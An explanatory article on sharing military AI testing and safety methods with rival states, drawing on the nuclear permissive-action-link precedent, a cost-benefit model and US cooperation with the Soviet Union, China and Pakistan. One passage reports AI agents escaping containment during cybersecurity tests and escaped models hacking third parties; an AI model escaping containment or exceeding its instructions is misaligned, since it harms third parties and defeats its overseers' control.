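# Sharing military AI safety and assurance methods with rival states

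## What would it mean to share military AI safety methods with a rival?

Sharing military AI safety methods means that one state, the donor, gives a rival state, the recipient, knowledge or tools that help it keep its own military artificial intelligence reliable and under control. The donor might offer a procedure for testing software, a record of what went wrong in past accidents, or a device that stops unauthorised people from using a weapon. The recipient keeps its weapons. Most proposals have come from American analysts since the late 2010s and concern Russia and, increasingly, China. They usually cite the precedent of the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

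### What military AI covers

*Code Command and Conflict* (2025), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines AI to include any digital or physical system that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, with more or less autonomy. In armed forces, that includes software that picks out vehicles in drone video, drones that navigate or attack without a pilot, decision-support tools that sort intelligence and suggest courses of action, and command systems that track forces and pass on orders. It also includes administrative uses. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre compare AI to the internal combustion engine, and their examples of military use begin with recruiting and promotion.

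Autonomy in weapons is decades old. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes among its examples the Phalanx, an automatic gun that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. In the late 1980s the United States built DART, a program for planning the transport of people and supplies. But according to the Belfer Center, AI became a strategic priority only in 2017, when the Department of Defense set up Project Maven to speed up its use of big data and machine learning.

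Machine learning makes the testing hard. In older, "procedural" AI, programmers write the rules themselves, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats it as ordinary software that ordinary software tests can handle. In machine learning, developers run many examples through a model and repeatedly correct its wrong outputs until its parameters (the internal numbers that turn an input into an output) give acceptable answers. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no plain meaning that an inspector could check against a specification.

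An engineer who has tested a bridge with loads of ten and twenty tonnes can infer something about how it will handle fifteen. Such inferences often fail for a learned model, because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. The Department of Defense says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly for this reason and partly because their outputs depend in complicated ways on the training data. Horowitz and Scharre describe systems that do well in the laboratory, sometimes better than people, and then fail badly when conditions change. They add that militaries have little data on some of the events that matter most, such as a nuclear attack. AI has become far more capable since they wrote, but *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan and colleagues, 2025) still counts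 poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of AI weapons.

Military use creates two further difficulties. Developers update these systems often, and a test result applies only to the version tested. An enemy will also try to make the system fail. In a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania list ways to do this, including deliberately corrupting data, hacking, and exploiting quirks in the algorithms.

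### Testing a target recogniser

Test and evaluation is how a military measures a system's performance, limits and failures, before and after it enters service. Assurance is the evidence and argument that the system will behave as intended in the conditions where the military will use it. Test results supply some of that evidence. Suppose an air force wants software that finds mobile missile launchers in drone video.

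The work starts with writing a requirement that can be tested. "Finds launchers reliably" is too vague. A testable requirement specifies the types of launcher, the altitude, the weather, the share of launchers the software must find, and how often it may mistake a civilian lorry for one. It also specifies whether a detection leads to an analyst checking the picture or a weapon firing. The Department of Defense wants its testers involved at this point because it is expensive to discover later that a requirement can't be tested.

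Testers then check whether the training images are labelled correctly and whether they cover snow, dusk and camouflage netting. If every launcher in the images stands on sand, the model may have learned to detect sand instead of launchers. Some images are kept out of training so that the developers can test the model on new ones.

The results of that trial go into a confusion matrix, a table that counts right and wrong answers of each kind. Suppose the trial has 100 launchers and 900 lorries, and the software flags 95 of the launchers and 18 of the lorries. It has found 95 per cent of the launchers, with false alarms on 2 per cent of the lorries, and 95 of its 113 alarms (84 per cent) are correct. Suppose the same software is then used over a region where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher. At the same rates, among 100,000 vehicles it would flag 95 of the 100 launchers and about 1,998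 of the 99,900 other vehicles, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct. Assurance therefore needs an argument that the test matches the conditions of use, as well as a test score.

Testers then put the recogniser on the drone, where the camera shakes and the radio link degrades the picture. They put out decoys and watch whether tired analysts start to approve every alarm. Where they can, they also use formal methods, mathematical techniques that complement physical trials. If the recogniser will guide a lethal autonomous weapon, American policy requires senior officials to approve the weapon when development begins and again before fielding. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created, explained this policy in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report.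 Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further by having developers certify such systems before the military awards a contract, using a standard document that lists the tests, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses.

The process continues after fielding. Crews log misses and false alarms, and engineers check whether performance has drifted from the test results. If the system's operating state changes, it goes back for more testing, which the same American policy also requires.

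A donor could share much of this, including how to write the requirement, check the data and lay out the decoys, without handing over the recogniser or any images. It can't pass on the standard of acceptable harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr held that technologists estimate how large a risk is, while society, at least in a democracy, decides how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A military that tolerates false alarms on 2 per cent of lorries can use the same test as one that insists on 0.02 per cent, so a rival that receives the test still chooses its own limit.

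### Why a military might cut testing

All of this takes time, and each side suspects that the other is spending less time on it. Horowitz and Scharre describe how this fear can fulfil itself. A country fields a system early because it expects its rival to do so, and the rival reasons in the same way. They call the result a "race to the bottom" on safety and see signs of it elsewhere. Commercial pressure seems to have raised the risk of accidents in self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots, and in the Second World War Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

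They don't think an AI arms race is under way, though. The adoption of military AI up to 2021 looked routine to them, and they point out that armed forces have strong reasons to want weapons that work. It is hard to establish how much testing rivals skip. NSCAI found "little evidence" that Russia and China had procedures as rigorous as the American ones, and said that their processes for testing and fielding autonomous weapons "are secret, if they exist at all". That is weak evidence, since Washington can't tell a secret procedure from a missing one. The commission had firmer evidence on Russia, which had sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of a race with China is also weakening safety standards in the United States, so the likely donor of safety methods is under the same pressure as the recipient.

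Sharing safety methods is an attempt to reduce the time and expertise the recipient needs to test its systems. Suppose a military would need eighteen months and a scarce team of specialists to work out how to test its recogniser against decoys. A commander who is afraid of coming second may drop the work. If a rival has already supplied a procedure that takes three months, dropping it saves much less time. This reasoning applies only if a lack of time or expertise was the obstacle. A government that is indifferent to the recogniser's mistakes, or whose officers hide failures from their superiors, won't test more just because testing has become easier. Sharing also carries a risk for the donor. Imbrie and Kania warn that the help that prevents accidents may let a competitor field effective systems sooner.

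### The "Permissive Action Link for AI"

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, explained the reasoning behind the proposal in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argued that deterrence discourages attacks but does nothing to prevent accidents. New military technologies spread quickly to states whose safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded, and the effects of their accidents may cross borders. Danzig concluded that the United States had to help its opponents keep control of their own technologies and reduce accidents.

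Imbrie and Kania's suggestion is closer to a transfer. In CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, they wrote that it may sometimes benefit both sides to share techniques that prevent accidents, "even to rivals or potential adversaries", and cited permissive action links as the precedent. They suggested sharing failsafe mechanisms and supervisory algorithms, which monitor another system's behaviour. This would come at the end of a long sequence, after common definitions, unofficial dialogues and joint work on testing standards, and only if those steps had gone well.

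Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The slogan is appealing because a PAL is a lock that, unusually, makes a warhead harder to misuse without making it more destructive. An AI equivalent would have to lower the chance of an accidental or unauthorised attack while adding little to the system's fighting power.

Matheny's career also links the institutions that took up the idea. CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*, an interview about NSCAI's work, introduces him as a member of the commission and the founding director of CSET. In 2022 he became president of RAND, which published the most recent version of the argument. Because of these links, the three institutions' uses of the analogy are not fully independent endorsements.

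In 2021 NSCAI raised the possibility of sharing one kind of safety method with rivals. It asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to fund research on features that would stop unauthorised users from operating or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. "If appropriate", these methods "could be shared with Russia and China" to help prevent the spread of such weapons and the loss of control over them. On testing, the commission wanted American officials to impress on both countries the need for rigour, but it reserved the joint development of standards for allies. It said in an endnote that it was "not clear" whether AI has any equivalent of the permissive action link (PAL), the lock used on nuclear weapons, and that the government would have to judge each case separately if one appeared. NSCAI's web summary of the chapter includes the research on locks but omits the sentence about sharing them.

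RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a commentary from January 2025, starts from the same PAL precedent and suggests that the United States may again make itself safer by making its competitors safer. It recommends avoiding technical matters where possible, because many techniques that make AI safer also make it more capable. It treats risk-management procedures and incident reporting as safer subjects, where China already had working rules from which Americans might learn. The commentary is mostly about civilian AI and includes failures of autonomous military systems as one danger among several. Its proposal has the same motive as sharing PALs, but it involves sharing procedures rather than devices that lock weapons.

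### Arms control and confidence-building

Arms control limits the weapons a state may have or how it may use them. NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify compliance, since inspectors would need short-notice access to the code inside the weapons and no military was likely to agree to that. Sharing safety methods requires no such inspection because the recipient promises nothing about its arsenal, but the donor may never find out whether the recipient used what it received.

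Confidence-building measures are closer to sharing, and people often discuss the two together. Horowitz and Scharre define them as actions that states take, alone or with others, to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the Incidents at Sea Agreement to avoid miscalculation between their forces. NSCAI proposed a similar agreement on "rules of the road" for autonomous systems, and a pledge by the nuclear powers that only humans will authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A state could follow all of these rules without learning how to test an autonomous system.

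The categories overlap at the edges. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American and Soviet experts worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War. The two rivals therefore shared technical knowledge to support arms control. An accident report can be either a notification or a safety method. If a state telephones its neighbour to say that one of its drones has strayed over the border, it is giving a notification. If it also explains that the navigation model failed because the training images contained no snow, and how its engineers found the fault, it is sharing a safety method. The "agreed reporting systems" that Danzig wanted could take either form.

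## Why would a state want its adversary's military AI to be controllable?

A state may want its rival's military AI to do exactly what the rival's commanders intend, because an accident on one side can start a war that neither side wants. Suppose a rival's AI system malfunctions or acts without authority. The country it harms can't tell the malfunction from a deliberate attack, so it responds with force. The rival, which ordered nothing, sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates.

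### How a malfunction could lead to war

In September 2026, shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, Melanie Sisson, an American expert at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese expert at Fudan University, published proposals for preventing this in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Baptista and Chen (2026) reported the experts' warning that Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

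Sisson was concerned with AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. An autonomous system might start such an attack because it had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been taken over by an intruder. The country under attack would struggle to tell whether its adversary had ordered the attack. Jiang described an exchange in which one country's automated defence responds to suspicious activity on its network, and the other country's system treats the response as an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened.

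There is some evidence that AI systems act outside their limits. In the summer of 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests (CNAS, 2026). The Center for American Progress also described recent cases in which escaped models hacked third parties. Because these cases involved companies' own models, they are weak evidence of how often a fielded military system would do the same.

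A government would find it hard to prove that such an act was an accident. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) points out that outsiders can't directly observe how much autonomy a system has. A government that truthfully blames its software will therefore sound much like one that is making an excuse. Jiang wants a military hotline on which a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The existing hotline has a poor record. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023, and that Beijing may need days to settle on a response. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American account of the September summit, according to which the two governments agreed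 to form a new channel for AI incidents. Preventing a malfunction is still worth more than explaining it afterwards if the channel takes days and leaders have only minutes to react.

The last step, responding with force, depends on people. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated an incoming American nuclear attack, but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. The system did not use machine learning, but Horowitz worries that a military that trusts its AI completely may cut or eliminate its watch officers. Those who stay may trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. He cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed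 its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

Horowitz also gives the opposing argument that militaries like to keep full control over their most destructive weapons, so it is not obvious why they would automate early warning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and argues that no democratic leader would survive proposing to let AI decide on nuclear use, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up such decisions. This is persuasive about launch orders, but the September scenarios only require a machine to do something that a frightened leader mistakes for an attack. Horowitz concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence to say which side is right, so a donor has to decide without it.

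### The donor's test

Sharing a safety method pays if the fall in the probability of an accident, multiplied by the donor's loss from an accident, exceeds the cost of facing a more effective rival plus the cost of leakage. In symbols:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > E + K

Here p₀ is the probability of a serious accident without sharing, p₁ is the probability with sharing, and L is the donor's loss if the accident happens. E is the donor's loss from facing a more effective rival, since the system that the donor helped to make safe will also work better in a war. K is the donor's loss from leakage, meaning whatever the recipient learns beyond the purpose of the exchange. The recipient may reuse a technique to make other weapons more powerful, or find out how the donor's own systems fail.

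As a hypothetical example, suppose a rival will run 100 autonomous patrol boats in disputed waters, with a 2 per cent chance over ten years that one malfunctions and sets off an armed clash. A shared test procedure would reduce that chance to 1.5 per cent. If a clash would cost the donor $1,000 billion, the reduction is worth 0.005 × $1,000 billion, or $5 billion. Suppose there is also a 3 per cent chance of a deliberate war, in which the improved boats would cost the donor an extra $100 billion. E is then 0.03 × $100 billion, or $3 billion. If K is $1 billion, the costs total $4 billion, and sharing has a net benefit of $1 billion.

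The donor breaks even if the procedure reduces the probability by (E + K) ÷ L, which is 0.4 percentage points. If the reduction is only 0.3 points, the donor loses $1 billion. All five estimates are uncertain, but in a close case like this one the answer depends on the reduction in probability, because it is the hardest to estimate. The donor can use wargames to estimate E, and it can limit K by reviewing documents before it hands them over. But it has no long record of accidents with such boats, and it can't see how much testing the rival would have done without help. Help could even raise the probability if it leads the rival to take more risks, and in that case no value of L can justify sharing.

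The rival will also do some of the testing anyway, because militaries want weapons that work, so p₀ is lower than it looks. But Horowitz and Scharre add that militaries arguably put safety second when they weigh the risk of accidents against the risk of falling behind.

RAND considers a related argument for sharing, that skilled Chinese researchers will sooner or later discover most of what American researchers know. It partly accepts this but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Eventual discovery would also reduce the benefit of sharing. If the rival would have found the procedure in two years, the donor gives up only two years of advantage and gains only two years of lower accident risk.

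### A reliable weapon is a more usable weapon

The most direct objection to sharing is that the same improvements often make military AI both safer and more effective. A missile that hits its intended target is both safer and deadlier than one that misses. Horowitz acknowledges that even modest exchanges of information might help an adversary make its AI "more reliable and therefore more effective". RAND expects militaries to use robust and controllable AI in more of their important missions, which would make China a more formidable competitor.

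A state may benefit when its rival's military AI is brittle. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces because their operators overestimated the system's ability to tell friend from foe. An adversary would have had no reason to help the Americans fix that fault. By the same reasoning, if Americans know that a Chinese recognition system can't see through a certain camouflage net, they should buy the net and keep the weakness secret.

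The objection is right about faults that appear in combat and mostly hurt the side that has them. Other faults are less useful to an enemy, which can exploit a weakness only if it knows about the weakness and can trigger it when it chooses. A malfunction may also come in peacetime, when the donor is trying to avoid a fight. Even in war, a state needs its enemy to be able to stop fighting. Horowitz and Scharre warn that wars could become much harder to end if machines fight faster than people can respond. A ceasefire is of little use if one side's drones keep attacking after their commanders order them to stop.

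In the donor's test, these are differences in E. E is large for a fault that matters only in a deliberate war, because correcting it removes an advantage the donor expected to have. If the fault could start a war by accident, E may be small and correcting the fault may lower p a lot.

### Would the rival take more risks?

Risk compensation means taking greater risks because a safety measure has made each risk smaller. The economist Sam Peltzman popularized the idea in 1975 by arguing that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, so fewer people inside cars died but more pedestrians did. The political scientist Peter Feaver applied similar reasoning to PALs, the locks on nuclear weapons. A government that trusts its locks may give nuclear weapons to more units or keep them closer to launch. According to RAND, American officials feared this would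 happen in Pakistan, which was one reason they did not share the locks.

RAND explains the objection for military AI with a car analogy, in which "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". In one outcome it describes, help from a rival makes a system slightly safer but still unreliable. The improvement is just enough for commanders to put the system into service, where it sparks a crisis. Without that help, the system might have stayed in the laboratory.

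In the patrol boat example, a small increase in the rival's fleet would be enough to make sharing not worth its cost. With 100 boats and a total risk of 2 per cent, each boat carries a risk of about 0.02 per cent. The shared procedure cuts this by a quarter, to 0.015 per cent. If the rival responds to the lower risk by running 107 boats, the total risk is about 1.6 per cent, and the expected benefit falls just below the $4 billion cost. At 133 boats the total risk is back to 2 per cent, and at 200 it is 3 per cent, so sharing has made an accident more likely. Some formal models of AI races also predict that lowering the cost of safety can raise the total risk.

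The evidence from cars on how much compensation to expect is mixed. When Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws in 2003, they found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that it made people drive more carelessly. The size of the improvement also matters. If the shared procedure halved each boat's risk instead of cutting it by a quarter, the rival could run almost 160 boats before sharing left the donor worse off, not counting the greater fighting power of a larger fleet.

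A government's reasons for taking risks also matter. Horowitz argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to automate dangerously if they are confident in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation. This complicates the decision to share safety methods, because the governments whose accidents a donor has most reason to fear may also be the most likely to use a safer system to take bigger risks.

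### Where the shared interest is strong and where it is weak

The donor's loss varies so much between systems that rough estimates of the probabilities are often enough to decide whether to share. The table applies the test to three systems, using hypothetical figures.

| Rival's system | Fall in accident probability | Donor's loss (L) | Expected benefit | Costs (E + K) | Fall needed to break even |
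|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear early warning | 0.05 points | $20,000 billion | $10 billion | $3 billion | 0.015 points |
| Patrol boats in disputed waters | 0.5 points | $1,000 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | 0.4 points |
| Tactical target recogniser | 5 points | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9 billion | 90 points |

The case for wanting an adversary's military AI to be controllable is strongest for nuclear systems. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have more potential than other agreements in either field. Both governments have acknowledged the danger. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China named "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of military AI.

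Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide by analyzing sensor data faster, but could also report an attack that isn't happening. Developers would have to train these systems on simulated attacks, which makes errors more likely. A state that helps its rival avoid false alarms loses very little if it has no intention of striking first, but would lose a great deal if it wanted to keep the option of a surprise attack. The rival might wonder which intention the state has.

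Safeguards drawn from nuclear command are a more complicated case, because a rival already wants some of them. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, considers what commanders of autonomous forces could borrow from nuclear practice. They have good reason to authenticate orders and to limit the damage that one compromised part of the network can do, since both measures protect their own control. They tend to resist safeguards that constrain them, such as a rule that a second person must approve an order to commit the force. A rival may therefore readily accept help with authentication, which it would probably have developed anyway, but refuse the two-person rule, even though that rule would have changed more.

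States also have a strong interest in their adversaries' AI being controllable where autonomous forces operate close to each other. Horowitz and Scharre list the South China Sea, the Black Sea and India's borders with Pakistan and China, and note that drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in several contested areas. A human crew can act on an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". AI has become much better at following broad instructions since they wrote in 2021, but a commander still can't foresee every encounter at sea. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) pointed out that shipboard defences, unlike nuclear command systems, could already act without a human decision.

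Testing these forces for malfunctions isn't enough, because, as Horowitz and Scharre warn, a system may follow its programming correctly and still do something its commander would not have wanted. A useful shared test would therefore put the boats through a tense encounter, such as a coastguard ship crossing their path at close range, and check whether they hold fire. Better testing would do less to address the speed of war. Johnson's *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* uses fictional scenarios of a clash in the Taiwan Strait to show how AI-enabled weapons might unintentionally spark a nuclear exchange. Part of the danger is that they make fighting faster and more complex and leave people with less control, which a weapon that passes every test can still do.

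The shared interest is weakest in tactical targeting. If a rival's recogniser mistakes fewer lorries for missile launchers, fewer civilians die, and a donor may value that for its own sake. But the same improvement helps the rival find real launchers. If those launchers carry the donor's nuclear missiles, a better recogniser could make the donor less confident that it could retaliate, and so less willing to wait in a crisis. Horowitz doubts that AI alone would make a strike on the launchers practical, because they can move while the attacker is still passing on their location. Even so, a donor would have little reason to help a rival recognise them.

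## What happened when the United States considered sharing nuclear safety technology?

Between the early 1960s and 2007, the United States considered sharing nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. It described its coded locks to the Soviets and later worked with Russian weapons scientists for more than a decade, but it withheld the locks from China and Pakistan. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) used archives and 20 interviews to compare the four cases and find out why they ended differently. The Americans gave away the least in the Soviet case, which is the usual precedent for sharing AI safety methods.

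### How the locks work

A typical nuclear weapon has a core of uranium or plutonium inside a shell of ordinary explosive. Its detonators need a high voltage to set off the shell with very precise timing. The designs of permissive action links (PALs) are secret, but the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, inferred from public documents that the lock probably interrupts the electrical path to the detonators. Its switches close only when an operator enters the right code, so the operator has no other way to power the detonators.

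Besides PALs, which guard against unauthorized use, nuclear weapons have devices that guard against accidents. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* describes sensors that keep a warhead from detonating until it has gone through a real flight, including, for example, the acceleration and heating of a missile's re-entry vehicle. Another safeguard responds only to a 24-bit signal that a fire or short circuit would almost never produce, and it locks up if a single bit is wrong. The signal isn't secret, because it only has to be unlikely to occur by chance.

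Early PALs were simple. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes them as electromechanical supplements to the rules on who may use a weapon. The document is probably a few years newer than its catalogue date, since it mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. The oldest type had a single four-digit code, and some artillery shells had only a mechanical combination lock with five digits. If a four-digit lock allowed unlimited guesses, a thief entering one code every five seconds could try all 10,000 codes in less than 14 hours.

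Later PALs have longer codes, of six or twelve digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong guesses. A thief with ten guesses at a twelve-digit code would have a one in 100 billion chance of success. Separate codes can unlock different groups of weapons, so a commander can release one group without releasing the others.

A thief could also try to bypass the lock, which was difficult but possible with early PALs. Some weapons carried false markings to mislead anyone who lacked the manual. Designers later built the lock into the warhead and surrounded it with a tamper-resistant skin. Bellovin found no sign that anyone can bypass the newest type, Category F.

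Building the lock into the warhead also made it harder to share. A built-in lock has to suit the warhead's wiring, timing and explosives, so its designer has to know about them, whereas a country can fit another's padlock to its own weapons without much discussion.

The United States developed PALs largely because it did not fully trust allies that had American nuclear weapons at their bases. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, became interested in the idea in 1960 and asked two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to study it. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, 1962), which committed the government to buying the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands.

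According to Bellovin, the American military strongly opposed locks on nuclear weapons. Officers resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working when they needed it. They accepted the locks when they saw that they could place locked weapons nearer the front without the Soviets capturing and using them. This was an early example of the risk compensation that worries critics of sharing. Installation was slow, and in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks. Strategic missiles in the United States had coded controls by then, but the launch code was 00000000.

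### The Soviet Union, 1961–1963

Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviets to have coded locks on their nuclear weapons too. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues through contacts in Chicago and at the Pugwash conferences, informal meetings where scientists and public figures from both sides discussed how to reduce the danger of war. The Americans passed on the concept that a coded lock could stop a weapon from working without an order from the top, and the fact that they thought such locks worth fitting to their own weapons.

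Disclosing that the locks existed put the United States at almost no disadvantage. Soviet engineers already knew how to make switches and combination locks, so they could work out the rest for themselves. They couldn't open an American lock just from knowing that it existed.

It is much harder to show that the Soviets adopted locks because of what the Americans told them. Ding dates the adoption to the late 1960s, but Bellovin reports that the Soviets declined an American offer of the technology in 1971 because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". They divided control of their weapons among the military, the KGB and a political officer. Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes that early Soviet weapons had no blocking devices, which came "much later". According to two experts cited in the Los Angeles Times (1991), by 1991 all Soviet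 long-range weapons had electronic locks that opened only with codes from the leadership.

These accounts can all be true. The Soviets may have fitted their own locks to some weapons in the 1960s and still refused American technology in 1971, either because they didn't need it or because they didn't trust it. In September of that year the two governments agreed that each would maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, as it saw fit.

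But even by Ding's date, the locks came several years after the speech, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want tight control over nuclear weapons. There is good evidence that the Americans passed on the idea and that the Soviets eventually had similar devices, but little evidence that the American idea led to the Soviet devices. The speech may still have been worth making, because under the donor's test in the previous section, a measure with almost no downside is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of an accident even very slightly.

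The locks also couldn't stop a plotter who had the codes, a limit that became obvious in August 1991, when hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command and one of the newspaper's two experts, said that three senior commanders had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. Blair found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on them.

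### China, 1982–1999

China asked for help with PALs in 1982, when Agnew became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, its nuclear test site. Agnew had studied the first of these locks for Congress and later directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, but he was by then a private citizen. He took the request back to Washington, and the Department of Energy refused it on the ground that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow such help. According to Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted (*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, 2026).

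Contacts between American and Chinese weapons scientists still grew. A Chinese delegation that visited Los Alamos in 1988 included Yu Min, the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, and in 1990 the head of the Los Alamos weapons programme visited Lop Nur. Bellovin also reports that China requested PALs in the 1990s.

In May 1994 Hecker and colleagues wrote a white paper for the Department of Energy on working with China. They believed that the Chinese had designed their weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe", so an accident that set off the explosive at a single point could have caused a nuclear explosion. The warheads also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. Hecker and colleagues added that China might already have received help with PALs from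 Russia.

Hecker's Chinese hosts particularly wanted to work on the safety and security of the weapons themselves. Hecker recommended including this among the first subjects, along with basic research, which he called "always the best place to start" for building trust. The State Department instead restricted the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and six government bodies supervised it. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories hoped to return to weapons safety after succeeding with the permitted subjects.

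The United States had reasons to be cautious about sharing. The Chinese scientists said that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. In October 1994, while Hecker's delegation was visiting their main laboratory in Mianyang, they carried one out without telling their guests. Hecker cites the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who found that this test helped China to develop more advanced warheads, several of which could later fit on one missile. Safety was also a real aim, and the Chinese said that their July 1996 test demonstrated insensitive high explosives. But it would have been hard for an American to help make such a warhead safer without also helping with the rest of its design.

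The programme got as far as a week-long demonstration in Beijing, in June 1998, of technology for guarding and tracking nuclear materials. In January 1999 a US House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox completed a classified report concluding that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads. The report also alleged that China was using the laboratory programme to gather intelligence, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also noted that contacts between laboratories could be valuable for safety and for command and control. By then China's weapons laboratories were breaking off contact.

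Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004. Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of Chinese warhead development, wanted a letter from the Americans stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The letter mattered to the Chinese because the Cox report had damaged their scientists' reputations at home. Much of the public, and even some of the scientists' friends and relatives, believed the scientists had stolen their achievements.

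Civilian cooperation continued, and before the 2008 Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker believes that China's weapons complex benefited indirectly through the country's civilian institutes, but admits that the Americans no longer had the direct contact they needed to check. By 2026 strategic competition had derailed official work on nuclear security too. That July the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, held an unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts near Beijing to keep the two sides talking (NTI, 2026).

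### Pakistan, 1998–2003 and after

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might steal one, and over the next several years the Bush administration spent about $100 million on a secret package to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The package included fences, helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, among other things, but not permissive action links (PALs), which prevent a weapon from being armed without a code.

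A guard can use night-vision goggles without telling the supplier how the warheads work or where they are. Fitting a modern permissive action link (PAL), a device that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, would by contrast have required each side to explain a good deal about its technology to the other. American officials also worried about risk compensation, meaning that a country with safer weapons might take more risks with them.

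The Pakistanis feared that an American device might contain a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons in a crisis. This fear was reasonable, because a PAL is designed to stop a weapon from working. Modern PALs respond to several kinds of code, including codes for disarming the weapon, testing the lock and changing the other codes. Pakistan would have had to make sure there wasn't another code that only the Americans knew. Its engineers could try millions of codes without finding a hidden one, and taking the device apart would help only if they understood everything inside.

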